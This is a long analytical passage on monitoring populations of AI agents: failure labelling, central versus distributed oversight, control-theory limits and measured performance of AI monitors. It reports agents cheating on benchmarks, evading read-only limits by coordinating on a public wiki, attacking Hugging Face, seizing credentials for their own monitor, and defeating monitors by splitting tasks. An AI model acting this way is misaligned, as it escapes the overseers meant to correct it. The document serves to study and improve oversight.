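Some labels are hard to check without the data used to assign them. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) assigned seven failure labels by fixed rules and had three AI models independently label 150 of the runs. The models never chose two of the labels, which the rules had given to 45 runs. Those two labels depended on technical data withheld from the models. On the other five, the rules matched the models' majority choice 77% of the time.

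Researchers who build a list of categories from scratch often read records until no new categories appear, as in *AgentRx* (2026) and *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026). *AgentRx* then froze the definitions and applied them to new records. This works if the new records resemble the old ones, but a population that is still learning may produce new kinds of failure after the list is frozen.

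Automatic naming can produce too many categories. *ProbeAgent* (2026) generated 536 descriptions from 1,244 failures, or about one for every 2.3 failures. Even if each is accurate, a reviewer who has to read them all saves little work. *OmicsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in biology, used a fixed list of 13 failure types alongside automatic clustering, and researchers edited every AI-written name by hand.

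The tool presented in *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) splits agents' records into single actions and has a model summarise each one in general terms. It then maps the summaries, placing similar actions close together, and highlights areas where one group of agents is unusually active compared with the others. A person reads a few actions from each highlighted area and decides whether they are a problem.

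The tool uncovered a flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. Some agents were copying the missing code from the project's saved history. After the test's maintainers prevented this, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. In three trials, a reviewer who followed the tool's suggested order would have reached the first clear case of cheating within four actions on average, compared with between 6 and 91 in random order. But the tool needs groups to compare, and it is less useful when every group cheats equally. An overseer of a single population might compare this week's actions with last week's.

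Zhong and colleagues also show why a description matters to an AI monitor. When they showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent using the same trick on another test, the model called it "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after reading a report that described the trick.

Descriptions can also make a monitor worse. The researchers gave four models six examples of cheating found with the tool. Two weaker models became better at spotting cheating, but the share of cheating runs caught by GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest of the four, fell from 86% to 58% at a 5% false-alarm rate. The examples may have made it focus on the listed tricks and overlook others.

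### Names that come too late, last too long or change behaviour

The later PHASEONE agent joined the board on 9 July, and its transcript ends a few days later. The investigators didn't work out what its name meant until mid-August, too late for anyone to use the information to stop it. Naming a pattern late is more useful if the pattern recurs. OpenAI's agents set up message boards repeatedly, so "improvised message board" remains a useful category even though the July board is gone.

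Overseers can sometimes act on a new pattern before they have a good name for it. They can give a group of similar actions a number, attach some examples and tell staff to pause anything that resembles the examples. Pausing actions before the cause is known will stop some harmless work, and staff may disagree about what counts as similar.

A name can also outlast its pattern. After Commit0's maintainers removed the old code from the project's history, agents could no longer copy it from there. A monitor that still flagged every look at the history as cheating would raise only false alarms. One safeguard is to check regularly whether a name still predicts what it used to. If early closures no longer lead to repeat complaints, the shop should drop the name or redefine it.

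Other names change the behaviour they describe. The label "poisoned" rested on the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had found their answers. Agents still warned newcomers not to look at their answers, and they pressed poisoned agents to join experiments that could ruin their own tasks, arguing that they had nothing left to lose. Some poisoned agents agreed, so an overseer could have used the label to predict which agents would take such risks.

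Developers can cause a similar problem when they turn a name into a target. Suppose the shop penalises any agent that closes a complaint before the customer replies. Agents might learn to ask a trivial question, wait for any answer and then close the complaint. The number of early closures would drop to zero, but customers would still send repeat complaints. The shop would notice this only if it kept counting them.

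### Live theory

Sahil, a researcher who has written a series of essays on the subject, proposes a different approach called "live theory", in which AI helps people form concepts locally, when they need them. Sahil also suggests the terms "adaptive theory" and "fluid theory", because the theories themselves would contain some intelligence.

*The effectiveness of systematic thinking* recounts that before the scientific revolution, people passed on practical knowledge mainly through long apprenticeships. Formal theories let strangers share knowledge without working side by side, but these theories left out local detail. Supporters of live theory argue that cheap, fast AI could remove this trade-off. People would share an informal statement of an idea, and AI would turn it into a precise version for each place. Supporters compare this to using translation tools instead of making everyone learn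 a universal language.

They also apply the idea to law, under the name "live governance", drawing on the political scientist James C. Scott. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott argued that governments simplify societies to make them legible, meaning easy to count, tax and control, and then force people and places to fit the simplified picture. German foresters in the 19th century, for example, replaced mixed forests with uniform rows of trees. Timber yields rose at first, but the forests later sickened. Supporters of live governance hope that AI will let institutions respond to local differences instead of having to erase them.

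Overseers of AI agents might share the idea of "work that an agent reports as finished but its user would not accept". AI could turn this into a rule about complaints closed before a reply in a shop, or about code that passes its tests only because an agent deleted the difficult ones in a software company. Each overseer would get a usable definition without waiting for a committee to agree on a general one.

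So far this is mostly an aspiration. *Scaling what used not to scale*, an essay in favour of the idea, concedes that live theory barely exists. There are prototypes, though, and Adiga's *Live Conversational Threads* describes a tool that lets people mark insights in research conversations and turn them into formal versions suited to their own context.

One objection is that local concepts are hard to share. If the shop and the software company each define unfinished work differently, a regulator can't simply add up their figures. Supporters reply that AI could translate between the definitions, and that designers could still standardize whatever has to be the same everywhere. They add that people have always understood even identical texts differently. That is true, but readers of the same text can at least point to the sentence they disagree about.

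Local concepts are also harder to check. Researchers could measure agreement in the tests above because everyone used the same definitions. If AI writes a new definition for each case, two reviewers may reach different results without either making a mistake. Supporters of local concepts acknowledge that formal systems are easier to examine and rely on, but expect this advantage to shrink as AI improves. The METR investigation gives reason for caution because its analysis agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time.

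A reader of the essays also objected that an AI system may be highly sensitive to context and use that sensitivity for its own goals. The reply was that "sensitivity", as live theory uses the word, includes caring about what matters to the people concerned, and that more local information alone will not produce it. This clarifies the aim but does not explain how to build such a system. An overseer who lets AI form the concepts would need other evidence that the AI is not defining the problem in a way that excuses the agents it watches.

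Finally, people need to be able to contest a judgement. If an overseer shuts down a company's agents for "colluding", the company will want to know what the word meant at the time. Supporters of live governance point out that few people can afford to challenge decisions in court today, and they hope AI will give citizens a larger part in shaping the rules. But helping to shape a rule doesn't give someone a way to appeal against its use. To allow appeals, the overseer would have to keep a dated copy of the definition behind each decision, which would make the concept fixed again, at least for that case.

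## Central monitoring and its limits

In central monitoring, one body collects the records and makes the judgements. The online shop kept every complaint and every edit to the notes in one system, and it had given one employee the job of making sense of them. This made it much easier for that employee to work out what the shop's agents were doing.

### Who holds the records and who judges them

An arrangement can meet one half of this definition without the other.

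| | One body judges | Several parties judge separately |
|---|---|---|
| **Records in one place** | A security team reads a company's whole log (central monitoring) | Several teams read the same log, each for its own purposes |
| **Records kept apart** | A regulator judges from the summaries that companies send in | Each company watches only its own agents |

A company can own all the records and still lack central monitoring. OpenAI owned its agents' records in the summer of 2026, but the leaders who handled the July break-in did not know that colleagues had already found the message board.

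A harder case is a company that attaches a copy of the same monitor model to each of its 1,000 agents. Each copy reads one agent's record and pauses that agent if something looks wrong. By the definition, this arrangement is not central, even though one model makes every judgement using the same instructions, because no copy sees more than one agent. No copy can therefore detect a pattern across agents, such as matching prices. But if the model mistakes a trick for routine work, all 1,000 copies will make the same mistake, which is a weakness people usually associate with central monitoring.

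The company could make the arrangement central by adding one program that receives the verdicts from every copy. That program could detect, for example, that 40 agents had aroused mild suspicion within the same ten minutes. It would assess the population as a whole, though it would hold only a very coarse record of each agent.

### Volume and delay

Critics of central monitoring object first that there is too much to watch. A population of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 1,200 or so agents on the main board in the Hugging Face incident formed about 720,000 pairs, and 10,000 agents would form almost 50 million. Doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so a centre that had to examine every pair would soon fall behind as the population grew.

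Most pairs of agents never interact, though. Redwood Research counted about 70,000 messages and files on the board. Even if each had passed between a different pair, they would have linked only about a tenth of the pairs. They all went through that one board, at an average of about ten a minute over five days, which is too much for one person to read but manageable for a program.

Records can also wait a very long time at the centre before someone reads them, though they usually arrive quickly. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of the incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

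Centralising the work can also shorten the wait for a verdict. Suppose ten sites have one reviewer each, who receives nine alerts an hour and can review ten. If alerts arrive at random and review times are exponentially distributed, as queueing theorists usually assume, an alert takes an average of 1/(10 − 9) = 1 hour from arrival to verdict. If the ten reviewers share a single queue, the average falls to about ten minutes, because no reviewer sits idle while alerts pile up at another site. This works only if each reviewer can judge alerts from all ten sites.

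### Knowledge that exists only locally

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that outsiders often lack the knowledge to judge local decisions. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay against central economic planning, he argued that an economy depends on knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place. The people on the spot have this knowledge, but they can't send it to a planner as statistics. Similarly, an AI agent handling a shop's complaints might close one early because the customer asked it to. A central monitor that sees only the time of each closure would wrongly count this as cheating.

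The argument that local knowledge can't be gathered centrally is weaker for AI agents than for people. A shopkeeper can't write down everything they know about their street, but much of what an agent knows about its current task is text, which a program can copy in seconds. Some facts are still missing from the text, such as whether a customer who has stopped writing is satisfied or has given up.

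Local knowledge may also reach the centre without anyone there reading it. In *Import AI 472*, Clark describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematical problems and some started to cheat. Other agents reported this through a feedback channel, but the organisers were not watching it in real time.

### Owners who will not share

Companies have reasons to withhold records, which may contain trade secrets, customers' data or evidence of the company's mistakes. After the attack on Hugging Face, two members of the US Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. One of them said the company refused to answer, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation by METR and Redwood, limiting it to roughly the week of the breach, which left out the agents' later attack on OpenAI's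 own infrastructure. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups need to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access.

This objection hardly applies to a company that monitors its own agents. When monitoring covers several companies, the usual answer is to make disclosure compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models classed as posing systemic risk to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. Such reports can help regulators hold a company to account, but a pattern that lasts a few hours will be over long before the report is due. A monitoring centre could get faster warnings by asking for less information, such as an hourly count of the actions that each company's safeguards have blocked. This count gives away few secrets, and companies could send it automatically.

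### A single point of failure

A population with only one monitor goes unwatched whenever that monitor breaks down. Engineers normally solve this problem with a backup. A monitor that is down 1% of the time leaves the population unwatched for about 88 hours a year, but if a second monitor fails equally often and independently, both will be down at the same time for less than an hour a year.

A backup monitor that runs the same model as the first doesn't protect against errors of judgement, because it will probably misjudge the same cases. Anderson recommends that monitors run on different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family. The same advice makes sense for two monitors meant to back each other up.

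A central monitor is also an attractive target for attack. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the tool that had raised the alarm about them. A backup would help in such a case only if it required different credentials. If the central monitor can halt every agent, a false alarm can stop them all, whereas a local overseer's mistake stops only the agents under that overseer.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

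The objections so far depend on circumstances, but two mathematical results limit any overseer, however well organised. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out the older one in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

Ashby considered a regulator that responds to disturbances in order to control an outcome. The variety of a set, V, is the number of different things in it. Suppose that under any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Then

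V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances)/V(responses).

The proof takes two steps. With six possible disturbances and two responses, the regulator has to use the same response for at least three of the disturbances. By assumption, those three lead to three different outcomes.

For example, a dial might have positions 0 to 5, with 5 followed by 0. A disturbance moves the dial from 0 by up to five steps, and the regulator is meant to return it to 0, but can only leave it alone or turn it three steps further. If the regulator turns the dial when it is at 3, 4 or 5 and leaves it alone otherwise, the dial always ends at 0, 1 or 2. No strategy can narrow the outcomes to fewer than three positions. To return the dial to 0 every time, the regulator needs six responses.

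The regulator also needs enough information to choose between its responses. If its only information is whether the dial has moved by three steps or more, it receives just two different reports and can't reduce the number of possible final positions below three, even with six responses available. A centre has the same problem if it receives the same alarm for many kinds of trouble and each kind needs its own remedy.

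### The data-rate theorem

Ashby's law counts possibilities but does not involve speed. The data-rate theorem does. Control theorists developed it around the turn of the century, and Girish Nair and Robin Evans proved a general version in 2004. It concerns systems of the form

x(next) = A·x(now) + B·u(now) + noise,

where x is a list of numbers describing the system, u is the controller's action, and A and B are fixed tables of numbers (matrices). A sensor observes x and sends the controller R bits per step without errors. Provided that the controller can influence every unstable part of the system, and that extreme values of the noise are rare enough, the controller can keep the average squared size of x from growing without limit if and only if

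R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|.

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of A, which describe how quickly deviations grow or shrink when the controller does nothing. The sum includes only eigenvalues with an absolute value of at least 1, because deviations associated with the others die away by themselves.

In the simplest case, x is a single number that triples every minute. The theorem then requires more than log₂3, or about 1.58, bits a minute. We can see why by ignoring the noise and supposing that the controller has narrowed x to a range 8 units wide. One bit can identify which half of the range contains x, which reduces the width to 4, but a minute later the tripling has increased it to 12. The controller's action can shift this range but can't shrink it, so at one bit a minute the range keeps growing. Two bits can identify the right quarter, which is 2 units wide and grows to 6 in a minute. With two more bits,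 the width after another minute is 4.5, so the range is shrinking.

### When coarse information is enough

Neither result proves that central monitoring has to fail. Ashby's inequality depends on the assumption that different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same response. If one response can give the same outcome for as many as k disturbances, the limit becomes

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances)/(k × V(responses)).

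If the dial had a reset button that returned it to 0 from any position, k would be 6, and a regulator could succeed every time just by pressing the button, without knowing what the disturbance was. Pausing all the agents in a population is a similar response. In the shop, it would end early closures, needless refunds and any other trick the agents might have invented.

A pause also leaves the customers waiting. An overseer who counts that as a failure needs more possible responses and enough information to choose between them. The variety an overseer needs therefore depends on which outcomes are acceptable. If it is acceptable for the dial to end at 0, 1 or 2, two responses are enough.

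The data-rate theorem is even less of an obstacle, because the rates it requires are tiny. An overseer trying to contain a deviation that doubles every minute needs just over one bit a minute. A thousand such deviations, growing independently, would require about 17 bits a second, far less than a phone call uses. A data rate below the theorem's minimum is therefore unlikely to be the reason a centre fails to keep up with its agents.

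The theorem assumes that the controller knows which quantities matter, how fast they grow and how its own actions affect them. This knowledge is hard to obtain. An overseer facing a pattern that nobody has described yet doesn't know which quantity to measure. The theorem also guarantees only that x will not grow without limit, which is not enough if a brief deviation can do irreversible harm, as when agents copy private data.

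Hayek's essay argues against central planning, but it also shows how coarse information can be useful. When tin becomes scarce, the people who use it need to know that it costs more, but not whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Similarly, a count of messages would have been useful for monitoring OpenAI's test agents, which were meant to work alone, even without the messages' contents.

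### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

A centre with plenty of information can still fail if it monitors the wrong unit. According to Anderson, Anthropic's monitoring failed against the GTG-1002 hackers because they had split their spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate agents. Anderson also cites Makins and colleagues, who showed that checking each agent's record separately fails against such splitting. As far as Anderson knows, all current monitoring protocols check records this way.

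A monitor that sees every part of a job could detect malicious jobs that a monitor seeing only one part would miss. Suppose one job in 100,000 is malicious, every job has 20 parts, and each part of a malicious job is of a kind twice as common in malicious jobs as in honest ones. A monitor that sees one part should raise its estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, which would not justify an alarm. If the parts are independent evidence, a monitor that sees all 20 can double the odds 20 times, which multiplies them by about a million and makes them about 10 to 1 that the job is malicious.

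Real evidence would be weaker than if the parts were independent, because the parts of an honest project also tend to occur together, as when a company tests its own security. The monitor also has to know which parts belong to the same job. A company that runs all the agents may work this out, but if the parts are spread over several companies, none of them has enough evidence to justify an alarm.

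### The wiki incident

In May 2026, another group of OpenAI's agents began leaving a very large amount of evidence in public. OpenAI had given them a task that involved looking things up on the web, and they were supposed to be able to read web pages but not write to them. They began leaving one another messages on DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki that anyone can edit. They asked for answers, pooled their results and exchanged ways around their restrictions.

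In a summary that Clark quotes, the outside researchers who found the messages put the total at 18,000 posts. Seetharaman and Satter report more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters story that made the incident public on 4 September. The larger figure may include posts on other sites, since OpenAI has said that the agents wrote to several.

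The site's moderator noticed the pages and began deleting them in June. This had little effect, because the agents set up replacements and the moderator had no control over the agents. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd discovered the activity only in late August, while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They could read what the agents had written, but they had to infer who was running the agents. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, server logs pointed to a cloud service that the company sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site.

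OpenAI could stop the agents, and the researchers think it did. They say activity fell sharply a day after the company found out. Nolan reports that the agents had by then been using the site for roughly two months. If this reconstruction is right, OpenAI took about a day to decide and act, and nearly all of the delay in oversight came before it found out. The moderator had noticed the odd pages by June but apparently could not tell whose agents were writing them, and OpenAI was not monitoring the obscure German website they were using.

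OpenAI also kept the discovery to itself. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that company officials had known about the incident for weeks. Four people said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to investigate such activity more widely, though OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said that it had considered the case similar to others it had already reported, and that the industry had no clear standard for disclosing such behaviour.

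The silence probably made it harder for others to look for the same pattern. Once the report was public, volunteers quickly found more sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). A company can therefore monitor its agents centrally without helping the owners of the websites those agents use.

### The case for a centre

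The best argument for central monitoring is that some patterns are visible only to someone who can compare agents. In Anthropic's pricing game, someone watching only one seller could not have known that its prices matched the others' to the penny. In the experiment with the overloaded queue, overseers who each watched one agent could all have truthfully reported that their agent was working hard on its task.

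A central body may also be able to stop all the agents at once. Suppose ten owners run 100 agents each, and each owner has a 90% chance of pausing their agents within an hour of a warning. If the owners respond independently, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%. A central body that is equally reliable and controls all 1,000 agents has a 90% chance of pausing them all within the hour.

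Both arrangements stop 900 agents on average. The centre stops all of them nine times in ten and none the other time, while the separate owners usually stop most of them. If harm is proportional to the number of agents still running, the centre has no advantage on average, and the separate owners are less likely to fail completely. The centre is better when a few remaining agents can keep the pattern going and pass it back to the others after they restart. A shared message board makes this likely, because any agent that returns can still read the instructions there.

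### Populations without a centre

Whether anyone could act as a centre depends on who governs the population. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government and published in August 2026, distinguishes three settings. The last two columns of the table below summarise what its analysis implies for monitoring and stopping a whole population.

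| Setting | Who could monitor the whole population | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs all the agents | That organisation | That organisation |
| Several organisations share a platform and agree on rules | The platform's operator | The organisations and the operator together, as far as the rules allow |
| Agents meet in an open environment, such as the public internet | Nobody, by default | Nobody |

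On a shared platform, the operator sits between the participants and can map which agents influence which others. No operator has that position on the open internet, which leaves a gap in population-wide monitoring. A particular concern in the report is that a few agents could gain a large share of the population's abilities or influence. An organisation could monitor its own agents perfectly and still miss this, because the concentration is visible only when its agents are compared with everyone else's.

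A new central authority could not close the gap just by asking for records, because it would often not know whom to ask. Commercial platforms can issue identities to the agents they host, but nobody issues them to agents that people run on their own machines. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of almost 90 agents per person. What looks like agreement among thousands of independent agents may therefore be the work of a few owners. Agents may also drift into a shorthand that people can't read, and in an open environment nobody is responsible for keeping their messages legible.

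Stopping a harmful pattern is no easier. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that suspend trading when prices fall too far, and software registry operators can withdraw a faulty program. But if a pattern spreads through several registries and marketplaces, their operators would have to act together to stop it. The Australian report finds that no standards body has brought them together to plan for this, and that it is unclear whether an operator would be legally protected if it interrupted everyone's service to stop a pattern.

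Alternatives to central monitoring include combining partial views from organisations that volunteer and using statistics to estimate what the agents that nobody can observe are doing. The report describes these methods as early-stage. Relying on volunteers also leaves a gap, because the owners with the most to hide have little reason to join.

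## Automated oversight by AI monitors

OpenAI's agents exchanged so many messages during their 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem that one person would need most of a year to read them, but an AI monitor could read them as they arrived. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, leading AI companies already have AI monitors review transcripts of the agents they use internally, and staff examine whatever the monitors flag.

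### What a monitor reads

A monitor can read an agent's actions, its messages, its chain of thought, or all three. If an agent uploads a file to an outside server, the action shows where the file went, a message may show which other agent asked for it, and the chain of thought may show that the agent knew the file was private. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that monitors work better with chains of thought than with actions alone, but warned that changes in training methods could erode this advantage. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

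Giving a monitor more to read can also make it worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that checks a coding agent's commands before they run. The monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Software removes the agent's prose, because the agent might write that the user has already approved a deletion, which could mislead the monitor. It also removes whatever the agent's tools have returned, since a web page can contain instructions planted by an attacker. When Anthropic put both kinds of text back, the monitor became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When Anthropic gave the monitor only the agent's actions, it missed fewer dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

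Subagents complicate this arrangement because their records show another agent's orders where the user's message would normally be. A monitor that read only a subagent's record would treat every order as coming from the user. Anthropic therefore has the monitor check the order when the main agent gives it, and check the subagent's full record when the subagent reports back. Agents that write to each other on an improvised message board have no such handover, so a monitor would have to follow the board itself.

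### When it reads and what it may do

A monitor that reviews an action before the agent takes it can block the action. One that reviews during a run can stop the agent before it does anything else. One that reviews after the run can only log what happened or alert someone.

The costs also differ. Suppose 100 agents each act every ten seconds, which adds up to a million actions in about 28 hours. In this example, checking one action takes two seconds and costs $0.002, reading 30 actions together takes ten seconds and costs $0.02, and overnight processing is half price. These figures are invented, but the share of actions treated as risky, 7.2%, comes from a sample of OpenAI's internal coding work.

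| When the monitor reads | Cost per million actions | Extra time for the agents | Average time from action to verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | $2,000 | 20% | None, as the verdict comes first |
| Before risky actions only | $144 | 1.4% | None for risky actions; no verdict on the rest |
| During the run, every 30 actions | $667 | None | Two and a half minutes |
| Overnight | $333 | None | About 12 hours |

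An agent can take another 15 actions in two and a half minutes, more than enough to post a stolen password where others can read it.

The table leaves out the largest cost, people's time. Anthropic's monitor wrongly flags about 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, checking all million actions would produce about 4,000 false alarms. If an employee spent five minutes on each, reviewing the false alarms from 28 hours of activity would take 333 hours. Checking only the risky actions would reduce the review time to 24 hours.

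Monitors for coding agents seldom involve a person. Anthropic's monitor blocks a flagged action and gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for another way to do its task, so most false alarms only make the agent retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. OpenAI made a related choice when it trained an automatic code reviewer. It accepted that the reviewer would find slightly fewer faults in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that people bypass a check that is slow or noisy.

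### Choosing which actions to check first

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* offers a framework for deciding where the expensive checks belong. By real-time failure detection, the authors mean automated monitoring that follows agents as they work, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or passes the case to a person. They argue that the need for it depends on three factors:

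- The stakes, which are high if an agent handles financial data or makes decisions about someone's health.
- Reversibility, since nobody can easily take back a payment, a deletion or a message.
- The agent's affordances, meaning what its design allows it to do. An agent that picks its own tools and keeps its memory between sessions can fail in less obvious ways than one that follows a fixed procedure.

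No single control catches everything, so the framework calls for several layers of controls, applied before actions, during them and across many steps. According to the framework, monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents.

In the online shop, this would mean checking refunds before the agents pay them and leaving closed complaints for the overnight review, because staff can reopen a complaint. Edits to the shared notes are harder to classify because, although anyone can delete a tip, thirty agents may have read it by then. In a population, how reversible an action is depends partly on how many agents have seen its result. This is a reason to check edits to shared files in advance, even when the content seems trivial.

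### Measured performance

Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. In the second, it reasons at length, but only about the actions the first stage flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

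| | Harmless actions flagged | Real overreach missed | Invented leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

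Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the monitor with people. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request for approval with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor stopped 89% of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than real users would. But real users approve 97% of requests, so they probably don't read them very closely either.

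BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test in which the monitor did far worse. The test varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. The monitor missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions, or 81%, and flagged about 20% of the harmless ones. Judging from the published figures, 51 of the missed actions never reached the AI model because fixed rules had already let them through. Miss rates depend on the test cases as well as the monitor, and this test was built to put the system under pressure, so an ordinary user should expect neither 81% nor 11%.

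OpenAI's equivalent is called auto-review. In a sample of 10,000 actions from the company's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent may work freely (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). A second agent reviewed the other 720, which would otherwise have gone to users for approval, and denied seven. In four of those cases the first agent found a safer way to continue, and in the other three it stopped to ask the user.

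In OpenAI's tests on invented cases, auto-review stopped 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions prompted by an attacker's planted instructions. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, a testing company, attacks by planted instructions succeeded 19% of the time against an unprotected OpenAI model and 5.8% of the time with auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI has since released a newer version, but the gap between 99.3% and 70% again shows how much the results depend on the test cases.

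### Would monitors have stopped the attack on Hugging Face?

Neither auto-review nor chain-of-thought monitoring was running during the tests that led to the attack. Afterwards, OpenAI ran auto-review on records from some of the agents involved and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. The company calls these experiments preliminary and gives no false-alarm rate.

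Even a reviewer that catches most dangerous actions may not contain a population of agents. If the roughly 700 agents in the attack had each made one attempt, and the reviewer had missed 9.7% of those attempts, as it did with overeager actions, about 68 would have gone through. One success could have been enough, since the agents shared working credentials on their board. Stopping the agents would have required a block on one to trigger a check on all the others or a halt to the whole test.

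OpenAI's plan does some of this. Its chain-of-thought monitors now examine reasoning, actions and sequences of actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft and sabotage. OpenAI requires them for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the more capable Astra models, it requires them for any work with tools. The company is also developing a way to halt every test of a given type at once, and a system that ends a test if the staff it has paged don't respond. It eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown, which would remove the slowest steps from the oversight delay. A mistaken shutdown does little harm in a test, but it would do more in a hospital or a payment system.

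Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection, because a monitor that can spot a problem in one transcript may not raise useful alarms across millions. The expected number of false alarms supports part of this argument. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a million actions contain 100 dangerous ones. At the rates Anthropic measured, a monitor would catch 83 of them and raise about 4,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 50 would be real. But the attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents discussing their plans for days. A monitor could have missed most of the evidence and still raised several alarms about the same test, which would be much more informative than a single alarm.

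AI models made mistakes when they analysed the incident for METR and Redwood. These mistakes are stronger evidence against relying on AI to describe a new pattern than against using it to raise an alarm. The investigators had asked for an account of what more than a thousand agents did and why, which is harder than noticing that one agent is planning a break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) therefore goes further than the evidence when it concludes from the mistakes that AI models may not be good at monitoring chains of thought.

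### Correlated failure

A company might hope to catch more by adding monitors, but this helps only if they make different mistakes. Let n monitors each give an action a suspicion score. Every score has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of ρ. The error of the average score then has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

For m independent monitors, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of monitors:

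m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 20 monitors and a ρ of 0.5, m is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding monitors would hardly help, because m cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.

The formula applies to average scores and can understate the chance that every monitor misses the same dangerous action. If each of the 20 monitors misses 10% of dangerous actions, and all 20 reach the same verdict on half of these actions but judge the other half independently, the correlation between any two is again 0.5. About 5% of dangerous actions would then get past all 20 monitors, whereas only 1% would get past two independent monitors.

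Correlation is a practical concern because companies tend to use their own models to monitor their agents. Anthropic used a Claude model to check Claude agents, and OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to check its coding agent. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note that developers often build monitors from their internal models, and that these monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents inside AI companies.

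The usual response is to use monitors from different model families. If that lowered ρ to 0.1, 20 monitors would be equivalent to about 6.9 independent ones. But a developer would have to send its internal records to a competitor or run an open model that may be less capable than the agents it monitors.

Using a different kind of judge does not guarantee different mistakes. When Anthropic compared its monitor with paid testers, the testers stopped 15% of the commands that the monitor stopped, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed. The correlation between their misses was low, at about 0.09, but adding the testers to the monitor would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6% because they caught so little. A second monitor therefore has to be good at catching harmful commands, as well as make different mistakes from the first.

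Overseers can also make monitors' errors less correlated by giving the monitors different things to read. An agent's plausible excuse may mislead two models from different companies, but it can't mislead a monitor that never sees it. Anthropic argues on these grounds that monitoring actions and chains of thought is complementary. Action monitoring may catch an agent that conceals its reasoning but attempts something forbidden, while the chain of thought may reveal the aim of an agent whose actions look innocent.

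### Models that protect other models

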